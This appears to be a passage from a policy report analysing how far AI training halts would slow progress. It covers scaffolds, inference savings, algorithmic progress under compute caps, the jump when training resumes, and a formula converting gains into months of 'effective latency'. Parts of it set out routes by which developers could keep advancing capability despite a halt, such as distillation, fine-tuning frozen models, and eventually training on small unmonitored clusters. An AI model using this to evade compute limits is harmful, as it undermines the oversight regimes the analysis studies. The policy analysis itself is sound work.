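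The second agent used between about two and nine times as many tokens, so some of this gain comes from extra inference compute. Its strategy also stayed the same. Even so, an unchanged model did better AI research within the same 10-hour limit, with software that most training halts would allow people to build. Many halts would also allow the training it did, because the models it trained were small.

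Models could write such scaffolds themselves. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that a coding agent with frozen weights can keep extending its abilities by adding tools and tests. For instance, it might write a program that tests one part of a system in isolation, then use it to check changes it could not have checked before. They expect the gains to end at a ceiling that depends on the weights. They have not tested the hypothesis, and their proof that the gains end assumes that a ceiling exists, so it does not show how high the ceiling is.

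Their experiments do give a reason for caution about running many copies. In tests on 55 real software problems, 30 agents built on one family of models often failed on the same problems, and on 23 of them, more than half the agents failed. The agents came from one developer and had similar instructions, so a more varied group might do better. But a company under a training halt can't train a new model that makes different mistakes.

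More chips and cheaper inference also raise R, because each lets the company run more copies or experiments. Inference savings are the part of the feedback loop most likely to continue after a training halt, because each one takes effect immediately and frees resources for finding the next.

The simple model can include these effects. The table keeps k = 1 and β = 1 and changes only the research input.

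| Research input | S after one year | S after two years |
|---|---|---|
| No halt: R rises in proportion to S | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| Halt: R rises with the square root of S | 2.3 | 4 |
| Halt: R doubles on the first day and then stays fixed | 3 | 5 |
| Halt: R stays at 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the second row, part of the loop remains. Each doubling of S raises R by 41% instead of 100%, so growth still speeds up, but much less than it would without a halt. The third row describes a company that immediately doubles its research input, perhaps by moving chips from training to research. For about the first 15 months, its software improves more than it would have with the loop intact and no extra chips. A large one-off increase in research input could therefore hide the effect of a halt during that time.

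### Whether labour or computing power limits research

The third row assumes that a company can double its research input. Whether it could do so by running more copies of its models depends on what limits its research. AI research needs labour, from people or models, to produce ideas, write code and interpret results. It also needs computing power to run experiments. If labour is scarce, thousands of extra copies working as researchers would speed up progress greatly, but they would mostly be waiting for chips if the company already has more good ideas than it can test.

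In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether a company can make up for a shortage of chips with more research labour. Results from their basic model indicated that it can, because labour and computing power can replace each other. A second model took into account that experiments near the frontier grow as the best models grow. Its results indicated that more labour or computing power is of little use without more of the other. The data cover only four companies and mostly come from before AI did much of the research, so they leave both possibilities open.

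Forecasters who expect rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips lean towards the first view. *TasteVal* cites 2025 work by Davidson and Eth on a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI keeps improving its software without more hardware. Its own results give this idea some support. A researcher who chooses experiments twice as well gets the same result from half the chip time, so better judgement can partly make up for scarce computing power. But this advantage applies to experiments run one after another, whereas a larger cluster mainly allows more experiments at once.

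METR's interviews also show that labour used to be a serious limit. One Anthropic researcher recalled that people skipped some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and said that AI had led them to try far more. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

The best argument for the importance of computing power uses the same interviews. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

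labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling labour alone makes progress 46% faster, and doubling research compute alone makes it 37% faster. Doubling both makes it twice as fast. Tadepalli reasons that if AI made Anthropic's researchers several times as productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them several times as many chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration, but that does not rule out growth in research compute.

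According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli assigns 44 of those percentage points to AI itself and the other 36 to the additional chips. The summary also quotes an Anthropic researcher who told METR that staff were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". On this view, METR was right to see no bottleneck in the coming year, but only because Anthropic was free to keep adding research compute.

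Tadepalli's division assumes that extra research chips cost the same however many the company already uses. If the cost rises as Anthropic takes chips away from customers or from training, Anthropic would have added fewer chips, and AI's share would be larger. Barlark reports that the marginal cost would have to rise about 2.5 times with each doubling of research chips for AI's share to return to 80%. Records of how Anthropic used its chips would be better evidence than assumptions about cost. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between capability and safety work, which might have helped, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway.

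Both sides may be right about different periods. When people had to write every experiment by hand, labour was often the limit. As models took over the coding, research compute became scarcer relative to labour. A halted company with plenty of AI labour and a fixed number of chips for experiments would then gain less from each additional copy of a model than Anthropic gained from Claude in 2026.

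If Tadepalli's 44% is right, AI labour alone made Anthropic's progress about 28% faster, rather than 67%. A halt on training would not remove the rest of the speed-up, because the research chips would still be there. But a government that also limited research compute would slow progress more than METR's attribution implies.

The freed chips can support either more AI labour or more experiments. Under AI 2027's forecast, using the training chips to run AI systems that do research would at least triple those systems' computing power. At OpenAI's 2024 spending levels, using the same chips for experiments would add only about 10% to the computing power for experiments, because other research already used far more than final training runs did. The table compares both uses under different assumptions about what limits research. It treats tripled computing power as tripled research labour, which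 is generous because people still do much of the work.

| What limits research | Effect of three times as much labour | Effect of 10% more research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Only labour | 3 times as fast | No change |
| Both, as in Greenblatt's formula | 1.8 times as fast | About 4% faster |
| Only computing power | No change | 10% faster |

The labour figure in the middle row is probably too high for a company like Anthropic in 2026, because Claude led only about a quarter of the research and some of the additional copies would duplicate one another's work. If AI supplied a quarter of all labour, for example, tripling the AI labour would raise total labour by half and make research about 25% faster. As the AI share rises, the possible gain approaches the figure in the table.

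People's time may also limit how much the models add. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Of those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Agents that rarely change strategy also need people to notice when an approach has failed. A company whose frontier training was halted would keep its staff and could assign more of them to supervision, including those who had been preparing the next training run.

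Companies could measure the effect more directly than outsiders can. They could randomly assign research teams to use either the newest model or an older one for several weeks, then compare how many useful results each group produced. They could repeat the test with different amounts of research compute. A waiting period before a new model is allowed to help with research would be a natural time to run the test.

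## Estimating algorithmic progress made without large training runs

Some AI methods help in training runs of any size, while others help mainly in the large runs that a halt forbids. The simple model of research under a halt ignored this difference. The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress is a threefold gain a year. At that rate, a fixed limit on training compute would allow about 5.2 times as much effective compute after 18 months as at the start. Experiments with small models suggest a gain closer to twofold a year.

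### Whether small runs are enough to find better methods

Much of the research behind today's models used very little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute the original researchers used for each. The Transformer, the 2017 design on which today's language models are based, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the improvements needed almost no training, often because they did the same mathematics more efficiently. Researchers could have made about half of the 36 with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with eight Nvidia H100 chips.

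A halt that stops only frontier training runs would allow experiments of this size. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also expects researchers with less compute to waste less of it and to look for methods that suit small runs.

His figures leave out failed experiments, and often the later work of testing an idea at larger sizes. Among improvements that needed significant training, the compute used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. On that trend, the median would reach 10^24 operations, the ceiling in the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, in 2028. Some of this growth may have happened only because researchers had more chips, so it doesn't show that they needed that much compute.

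The main argument against relying on small runs is that their results often don't carry over to large ones. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Ideas that fail at small scale can also work at large scale. Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, so training a model the size of GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been wasted effort, and a team that tried it then might have dropped the idea.

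Testing a method at several sizes helps researchers avoid both mistakes, but during a halt they could not check the extrapolation with a frontier run. They would build a list of promising methods, and some would fail when training resumed.

### Improvements that depend on scale

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares two hypothetical training methods. Method A is scale-independent. It halves the compute needed to train a model to a given standard, whatever the size of the run, so its compute-equivalent gain is always 2. Method B is scale-dependent. Its gain is also 2 in a run of 10^15 operations, but it grows with the size of the run and reaches 1,000 at 10^25.

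If B's gain grows steadily, it rises about 1.9 times with each tenfold increase in compute, and at 10^20 operations it is about 45. A researcher limited to 10^15 operations sees no difference between A and B. If everybody adopted B, nobody discovered anything else, and training runs grew tenfold every year, training would seem to become 1.9 times more efficient each year compared with the old method. If a halt froze the size of the runs, this apparent progress would stop at once.

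*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates how much of past progress was like B. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models, changed one feature at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. They then trained three designs at a range of sizes: a modern Transformer, a Transformer without most of the later refinements, and an LSTM, the kind of network that Transformers replaced.

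Most single changes gave a gain of less than 2x. On small models, all the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, gave a gain of 7.9x. The separate gains multiply to 21.7x, so the improvements overlapped. The refinements made after 2017 helped about equally at every model size, but the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with model size, from about 8x to 29x within the range of the experiments.

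The table gives their extrapolation to about 10^22 operations, the size of a typical large training run in 2023. The last column compares logarithms because the gains multiply.

| Source of improvement | Gain | Share of total | Depends on scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 | 72% | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 | 16% | Yes |
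| All the other improvements included | 2.6 | 12% | No |
| Together | About 3,360 | 100% | |

At 10^16 operations, the gain over the whole period might have been only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over a decade.

The Transformer therefore supports both sides of the argument about small runs. Its inventors needed only one machine, but companies got most of the benefit by scaling it up. Gundlach and colleagues put its advantage over the LSTM at a factor of about 77 for the run sizes of 2017, and larger runs raised it to several hundred. They conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress and prevent researchers from recognising the most important ideas.

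That conclusion is disputed, partly because it depends on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the results have to hold across about five orders of magnitude of compute. A small error in estimating how quickly the LSTM improves with size would change the large multipliers a lot.

The study also included no experiments on training data, which may have improved more than the algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined public training methods and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, in runs of up to 10^19 operations. Better data gave a gain of 12 and better methods gave a gain of 3.7. Neither gain required larger runs, so a cap on compute would not have prevented either.

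Patel and Han doubt that better data would help large models as much as small ones. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Most of their datasets were also selected from the same collection of web pages, and better selection can improve a dataset only so much. They did not test synthetic data, which is text written by models and might get around that limit.

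Other evidence suggests that Gundlach and colleagues understated the importance of scale. They assigned a fixed gain of 2 to mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of a model works on each word. Forethought cites studies that found gains of 7 and 20, which grew with the size of the run. It also warns that the past may be a poor guide, because methods that nobody has had reason to look for could become useful in larger runs.

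A fixed limit on compute would probably slow algorithmic progress well below its recent pace, but better data alone should keep it from stopping.

### Why estimates of the yearly rate differ so much

The rate of algorithmic progress is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives 3 to 60. At the low end, Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. He excludes the Transformer itself and the better balance between model size and data.

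The table shows how each rate would affect a fixed limit on training compute over 18 months if the rate continued under the limit.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Gain after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core learning algorithms since 2018, with the exclusions above | About 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Patel and Han | Public methods and data, small runs, 2019–25 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Forethought, from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper | Pretraining with runs held at 10^18 operations, including the switch to the Transformer | 1.9 | 2.6 |
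| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–23 | 3 | 5.2 |
| Anson Ho of Epoch AI, best guess in 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10 | 32 |
| Scher, 2025, best guess | Catching up with an existing capability | 20 | 89 |
| Top of the range in *The Closing Window* | Reaching a given capability | 60 | 465 |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from the difference between matching an existing capability and reaching a new one. Once a strong model exists, developers can train a smaller one on its outputs, a method called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% as much training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation also does little to improve the best models, because the smaller model learns to reproduce what the larger one can already do.

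The estimates also cover different stages of training. The threefold figure covers only pretraining, but Epoch AI cites a study that found the gains from early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests were equivalent to using about ten times as much training compute. Ho's guess of 10 includes improvements of this kind.

All the estimates are statistically weak. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so researchers often have to fit a trend to a handful of models, and at one level of capability this gave an absurd estimate of 30,000-fold progress a year. The 95% confidence interval for the threefold estimate runs from 1.5 to 64. Ho's own 80% range is 2 to 50, and he says his best guess might change from day to day.

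Estimates of algorithmic progress can also include improvements in hardware. Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 by early 2026, a 600-fold fall. Byrnes attributes a factor of roughly 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to more efficient use of the chips. The last three multiply to 100, or about 1.9 times a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) attributes a 700-fold fall in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's level to algorithmic progress, or about 2.5 times a year. Both estimates hold capability at a low level that small runs can reach, so they are more relevant to a developer whose training compute is capped than estimates from the frontier are.

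A capped developer could also gain by copying others. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that improvements available to all developers raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5, and that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. During a long halt, less efficient companies could learn much from published work and from staff who changed jobs, even if nobody discovered anything new.

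The right rate to assume for a halt depends on how far the permitted models are behind the best existing one. While they are far behind, the catch-up estimates of 10 to 20 are more relevant. Once they draw level, they can gain little more from distillation, and a rate between 1.5 and 3 seems more likely. Better measurements would also be valuable for other questions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulated whether AI progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, and found that the rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty.

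### Where the gains take effect

Some discoveries reduce the compute needed to run existing models. Tadepalli uses an estimate that the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science falls by a factor of about 3.2 each year, after allowing for better hardware. If that continued for a year, a company could run 3.2 times as many copies on the same chips. If it used the freed compute for longer reasoning instead, the results of McFadyen and colleagues suggest that its score on FrontierMath would rise by about 6 points.

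The saving would probably shrink during a halt. Byrnes thinks most of it comes from distillation, because companies can use each new frontier model to train a better small one. If a halt stopped only frontier runs, companies could still distil their best existing model, but they would have no better one to distil after that. Savings from more efficient software have limits too. For example, a chip can't be more than fully used, and engineers can store a model's numbers in fewer bits only up to a point.

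Other discoveries improve existing models through fine-tuning, if the halt allows it. A single discovery of this kind could undermine a halt more than any other kind. If researchers found another method as valuable as reasoning training, companies could apply it to their best models within months. Scale dependence would not prevent this, because those models are already large.

During the halt, better pretraining methods can only help new models that are small enough to be legal. Suppose the limit is 10^24 training operations and the best existing model used 10^26. Permitted models then need a 100-fold gain in training efficiency to match it. This takes about 18 months if efficiency improves 20-fold a year, about four years if it improves 3-fold, and about ten years if it improves 1.6-fold. After that, each further improvement takes permitted models further beyond the best model that existed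 before the halt.

To cancel a threefold yearly gain, a regulator would have to lower a limit of 10^24 to about 1.9 × 10^23 after 18 months. *The Closing Window* argues that lowering limits works only for a time, because dangerous training would eventually fit on small, unmonitored clusters of chips, and perhaps one day on a single consumer graphics card. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly predicts that some methods will improve models that stay below regulatory thresholds.

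Forethought is more optimistic about fixed limits. Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If much of that fall depended on training runs getting larger, a fixed limit would stay effective for longer than they expect, and their case for restricting research would be weaker. The small-run estimates support this for models meant to surpass the best existing one. They are less reassuring about models still catching up, because distillation works well at small scale.

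### The jump when training resumes

Companies could use the remaining discoveries once training resumes, when they may also have many more chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If a halt lasted 18 months while the available chips and the methods both kept improving at their usual rates, the chips would support a run 11 times as large as before the halt, and better methods would make each operation worth 5.2 times as much. The next run could use 58 times as much effective compute as the largest run before the halt.

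Companies would have had the same amount of effective compute after 18 months without a halt. In this extreme case, the halt would delay the next models only by the time it takes to train them. If chips and methods each grew at half their usual rate, the next run would have about 7.6 times the effective compute of the last one before the halt, and about nine months of the delay would be permanent.

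Scale dependence makes the jump harder to predict. Forethought points out that a method with a threefold gain in permitted runs might have a hundredfold gain in a much larger run. So although scale dependence helps a fixed limit hold, it could make the jump larger once the limit is gone. But some methods that looked good in small runs would work less well in large ones, and careful companies would increase the size of their runs in stages.

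*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models how growing compute affects the value of a pause. At full speed, it takes 18 months to go from AI that can fully automate programming to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. In the scenario, available compute doubles every six months, and the speed of research rises with the square root of the compute it uses. Better AI models also speed up research.

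In a 12-month pause at the start, compute quadruples, so research restarts at twice its earlier speed. If a level of capability would have arrived in month t without the pause, it now arrives in month T, where

2^(T/12) = 2^(t/12) + 1

For the end of the scenario, t is 18. The right side is then about 3.8, and T is about 23. A 12-month pause therefore delays the final stage by only about five months, because development takes about 11 months after the restart instead of 18.

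Gan distinguishes two sources of danger. State hazard is the monthly risk from having a model of a given capability in operation, so it adds up over time. Step hazard is the risk of moving to a more capable model. It depends on how far capability advances but not on how quickly. If nobody learns anything about safety during the pause, step hazard is the same with or without it, and the change in total hazard is

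(length of pause × state hazard of the paused model) − (state hazard avoided by spending less time at each later level)

A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the hazard and avoids 0.201. The total hazard therefore falls by 0.173, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%. The pause lowers risk even without any safety research, because the model is fairly safe during the wait and developers then pass more quickly through the levels at which models are much more dangerous.

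A later pause is less useful because people are exposed to a more dangerous model while they wait. In Gan's scenario, a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk. If compute stops growing, a pause at any time raises the risk, because no faster restart makes up for the wait. A pause would also raise the risk if every model were equally dangerous, because it would add months of exposure.

All of this assumes that safety research achieves nothing. If it works as well as Gan's main scenario assumes, an immediate 12-month pause that moves research compute to safety cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, provided that development then resumes at its original pace. Even under these conditions, a pause that starts after month 16.7 backfires, because by then the existing model is very dangerous and little development remains that could benefit from the extra safety research.

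These probabilities come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not forecasts. Gan chose several other values for illustration, and also assumes that danger ends when the scenario does. More importantly, Gan's pause stops all capability research, whereas most training halts would let small-scale research continue, making the restart even faster. Better scaffolds and more inference would also make the existing model more capable during the wait, and possibly more dangerous, which would weaken the case for a late halt.

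The usual objection to a pause is that unused compute would make the restart dangerously fast. The AI Futures Project has warned that this could happen when an international agreement ends. Gan's result doesn't rule this out, because Gan assumes that the hazard of each step doesn't depend on how fast developers move. If developers had no time to test one model before training the next, each step would become riskier, and a faster restart could cancel the benefit of the pause.

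One reply is that the jump might be small, because companies would have less reason to buy chips that they could not use for training. But inference would still create demand, and some contracts already run into the next decade. Another reply is that companies need not return to full speed when a halt ends. In Gan's scenario, a company that restarts a year late can follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety research or customers. A rule that held companies to that share would prevent the jump, but it would have to take effect just when they had the most to gain from breaking it, because they would have a year of untested ideas and four times as many chips.

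## Converting the gains into months of latency

Better scaffolds raise test scores, better training methods save compute, and extra chips let a model work for longer. An analyst can compare these gains with one another, and with the time a company takes to stop its training runs, by converting them all into months of ordinary progress. Under middling assumptions, a year-long halt on all frontier training has an effective latency of about four and a half months, with a plausible range of about two to twelve months.

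### The formula

Suppose a company detects a dangerous ability in a model and stops its training runs L months later. Until then, it keeps its usual pace of v doublings of capability a month, which adds vL doublings. During the halt, scaffolds and other permitted activities add another G doublings and then run out. The company ends up vL + G doublings beyond where it was at detection. At its usual pace it would have got there in (vL + G)/v months, so

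effective latency = L + G/v

The result is the length of an unhindered delay that would have led to the same place. G includes only realised gains. The base-2 logarithm of a gain expressed as a factor is the number of doublings, so a fourfold gain is 2 doublings and a tenfold gain is about 3.3.

METR's time horizon is a convenient measure of the pace, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate, which falls as tasks take people longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent takes, which is usually several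 times less than a person.

By November 2026, time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. That is about 0.28 doublings a month, or a tenfold rise each year. If a company takes one month to stop training and its existing models then gain a fourfold increase in time horizon, the effective latency is

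1 + 2 × 3.6 = 8.2 months

The formula works with other measures, as long as the gain and the pace are in the same units. For example, dprkay noticed that two unreleased models in METR's chart of Anthropic's progress had the same dates as public ones, and took each pair to be two versions of one pretrained model. The versions in each pair differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points on Anthropic's capabilities index. The index was rising by 29 points a year, so the difference equaled about three weeks of progress.

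### Gains that run out and gains that continue

The formula gives a single answer only if the gains stop. If capability keeps rising at a fraction r of the old pace, then after t months of halt the company has made

L + G/v + rt

months of ordinary progress since detection. Here G stands only for the gains that run out. With r at a quarter, each year of halt contains three months of ordinary progress. In the example above, the total would be 11.2 months after one year, 14.2 after two and 38.2 after ten. No finite latency describes such a halt, which is really a slowdown to a quarter of the old speed after an initial jump.

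The two kinds of gain together determine how long a halt can keep a company below a dangerous level. Suppose that level was 12 months of ordinary progress away when training stopped. With only the continuing gains, which come at a quarter of the ordinary speed, the company would take 48 months to reach it. If it also quickly made the fourfold gain, worth 7.2 months of ordinary progress, the remaining 4.8 months of progress would take about 19 months at quarter speed. The halt would then postpone the dangerous level by only about seven months.

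Continuing gains can still have a finite total if they shrink fast enough. If a halt allows three months of ordinary progress in its first year, and each later year allows half as much as the year before, the total approaches six months but never passes it. A year of data can't distinguish this case from a steady slowdown. An analyst with only a year of data should therefore report the progress so far and the current pace, not a final latency.

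### Converting compute-equivalent gains

Compute-equivalent gains need a slightly different calculation, because effective compute multiplies by a roughly constant factor every year:

months = 12 × log(gain) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Suppose effective compute had been growing 15-fold a year, from a fivefold increase in training compute and a threefold improvement in methods. A tenfold gain then equals 12 × log 10 ÷ log 15, or about 10, months of growth at that rate. Taking 10/15 of a year would give eight months, which is too low because the growth compounds.

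The figure of fifteenfold annual growth in effective compute is probably out of date, because the threefold annual improvement behind it leaves out post-training. Anson Ho's best guess for all stages of training is a tenfold annual improvement, which would make effective compute grow about 50 times a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain in effective compute is worth seven months. It would be worth 12 months at the low end of Ho's range and five at the high end.

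The answer also depends heavily on the task. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned to follow instructions, had a gain above 3,900 on following instructions and above 130 on some other language tests, but no gain on many tests. At 15 times a year, the first two figures convert to more than three years and nearly two years. An analyst should therefore state which task a figure in months refers to, and should not treat a large gain on one task as years of general progress.

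### Adding up the sources without counting twice

Suppose scaffolds alone would triple a model's time horizon, extra inference compute alone would double it, and new discoveries alone would raise it 1.5 times. The gains multiply to a ninefold increase if each fixes a different weakness, but the total is only threefold, the largest single gain, if all three fix the same one. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the combined gain equals between 5.7 and 11.4 months of progress.

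Improvements can overlap a lot in one subject and very little in another. Davidson and colleagues report compute-equivalent gains for a model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text, with and without a vote among several of its answers. Voting raised the gain from about 5 to more than 6 on science and engineering tests, and from more than 67 to more than 2,000 on mathematics tests. These figures are mostly lower bounds, so the ratios are rough, but voting clearly added far more in mathematics.

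An analyst could base a middle estimate on the pretraining experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, where overlap removed about a third of the gain, measured in doublings. The same loss would reduce the ninefold gain to about 4.3-fold, worth 7.6 months. This is only a stopgap until someone measures scaffolds and inference together, because they may overlap more or less than changes to pretraining do.

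Four rules prevent most double counting:

- Put all the gains in the same unit before combining them. Multiplying factors is equivalent to adding months, so once every gain is in months, the analyst adds them and then subtracts the overlap.
- Measure each gain with the others already in place. If a new scaffold needs ten times as much inference compute, compare it with the old scaffold at that larger budget.
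- Count AI research only through its results. Existing models help people to find better scaffolds and cheaper ways to run models, so an extra allowance for faster research would count those improvements again.
- Start from the best setup the developer had on the day of the halt, including its unreleased models.

Gains can also reinforce one another. For instance, a scaffold that lets a model check its own answers makes repeated attempts more useful. The true total could then exceed the product, so even 9 is not a strict maximum.

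### Three halts worked through

The three examples below each cover one year, with a formal latency of one month and a pre-halt pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. They assume that everyone complies and that no new model small enough to be legal overtakes the best existing model during that year.

#### A halt to pretraining only

A company under this halt can still improve its best model through reinforcement learning, and there is some evidence of how much. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the company's capabilities index with pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3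 also had nearly equal losses and scored 127, 142.5 and 149.

Anthropic's three models, released over eight months, improved by about 15 points a year. OpenAI's three, released over 11 months, improved by about 24 points a year. Anthropic's usual pace before October 2025 was also about 15 points a year, if its later pace of 29 was 1.9 times as fast. Capability therefore kept rising at least as fast as usual with almost no improvement in pretraining. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, considers it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years before early 2026. If so, OpenAI went through something like an unintended halt to pretraining and still progressed quickly.

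But reasoning models arrived during those years, and that boost may not come again. A commenter in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the pace of progress on a similar index doubled once for each company, in 2024 for OpenAI and in late 2025 for Anthropic. The commenter suspects that both got the same boost from reasoning training at different times.

Pretraining also seems to have become more important again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. gw attributes this to two years of stored gains that OpenAI could use when it resumed scaling. Either way, a halt to pretraining would now remove more progress than the 2024–25 figures suggest. The middle estimate below therefore assumes that half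 the old pace continues. It adds nothing for scaffolds or inference, because the 2024–25 record already includes them.

#### A halt to all frontier training

This halt freezes the weights of the best models, but gains can still come from scaffolds, extra inference compute and new discoveries that work with the existing weights, mostly cheaper ways to run models. In the earlier evidence, scaffolds added between nothing and about as much as one new model. OpenAI's main releases in the second half of 2026 came about two months apart, so a gain equal to one new model is worth about two months of progress, or a little over half a doubling. The high estimate is one doubling, to allow for larger gains in fields where few people have tried the models yet.

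Nobody has measured how many doublings of time horizon the other two gains would add for current models. Returns to inference compute diminish steeply on most tests, so half a doubling from several times as much compute seems a reasonable guess. The middle value for discoveries is also half a doubling, because no better estimate is available.

#### A halt that also stops research use of the best models

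If people could no longer use the best models for AI research, they would lose the speed-up of about 67% that METR's estimates imply for Anthropic. Research would then run at about 60% of its previous speed, with a plausible range of 47% to 81%. The actual slowdown would probably be smaller, because researchers could switch to slightly older models. The scaffold gain stays the same, because engineers could still build the most useful scaffolds within a year, even working more slowly.

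#### Inputs and results

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months per doubling before the halt | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | Measured on software tasks |
| Formal latency, in months | 1 | 1 | 1 | Assumed |
| Share of the old pace that continues without pretraining | 25% | 50% | 100% | High value measured in 2024–25; others assumed |
| Scaffolds and elicitation, in doublings | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Assumed, guided by measurements on other tests |
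| More inference compute, in doublings | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | Assumed, guided by measurements on other tests |
| New discoveries usable with frozen weights, in doublings | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | Assumed |
| Share of discoveries left without research use of the best models | 47% | 60% | 81% | Calculated from METR's estimates for one company |
| Overlap between sources | Complete | A third of the total | None | Assumed; middle value measured in pretraining |

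For the halt to all training, the middle values of the three gains add up to 1.5 doublings. Overlap removes a third of that, leaving one doubling, or 3.6 months. Adding the month of formal latency gives 4.6 months. The last column of the next table shows which input changes the middle result most when only that input varies across its range.

| Halt | Low | Middle | High | Most influential input |
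|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 4 months | 7 months | 13 months | Share of the old pace that continues (a difference of 9 months) |
| All frontier training | 1.9 months | 4.6 months | 11.8 months | Overlap (3.6 months) |
| All frontier training, and research use of the best models | 1.9 months | 4.1 months | 11.1 months | Overlap (2.9 months) |

The figures for the halt to pretraining cover only its first year. In the middle case, each further year would add six months, for a total of 13 months after two years. In the high case, the first-year total of 13 months means that the company progressed as much as it would have without the halt.

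Discoveries might also continue under the halt to all training. If they added another half a doubling each year, the total would grow by up to 1.8 months a year, about 15% of the old pace. The gap between the two halts, only 2.4 months after one year in the middle case, would therefore keep widening.

Stopping research use of the best models reduces the middle result by only half a month. But the formula leaves out stored gains, which are most of what AI research produces during a halt. With research at 60% of its old speed, far fewer new methods would have accumulated by the time training resumes. Judging the rule by effective latency alone would therefore undervalue it.

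Developers could replace several of these guesses with measurements. Before any halt began, a company could measure how much the improvements overlap by testing one frozen model with each improvement separately and then with all of them together. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies track how much AI research their models perform and how they divide their computing power. Tracking both regularly would narrow the estimates for inference and discoveries. The share of progress that survives a halt to pretraining is harder to measure in advance, because it depends on how much reinforcement learning can still add to a fixed base model.

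### Weaknesses of the conversion

A gain counts for fewer months when the earlier pace was faster. The table converts a fourfold gain into months at four paces. The figures for 2025 and before come from Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

| Pace before the halt | Doubling time | Value of a fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average up to 2025 | 210 days | 13.8 months |
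| 2024 | 185 days | 12.2 months |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 8.9 months |
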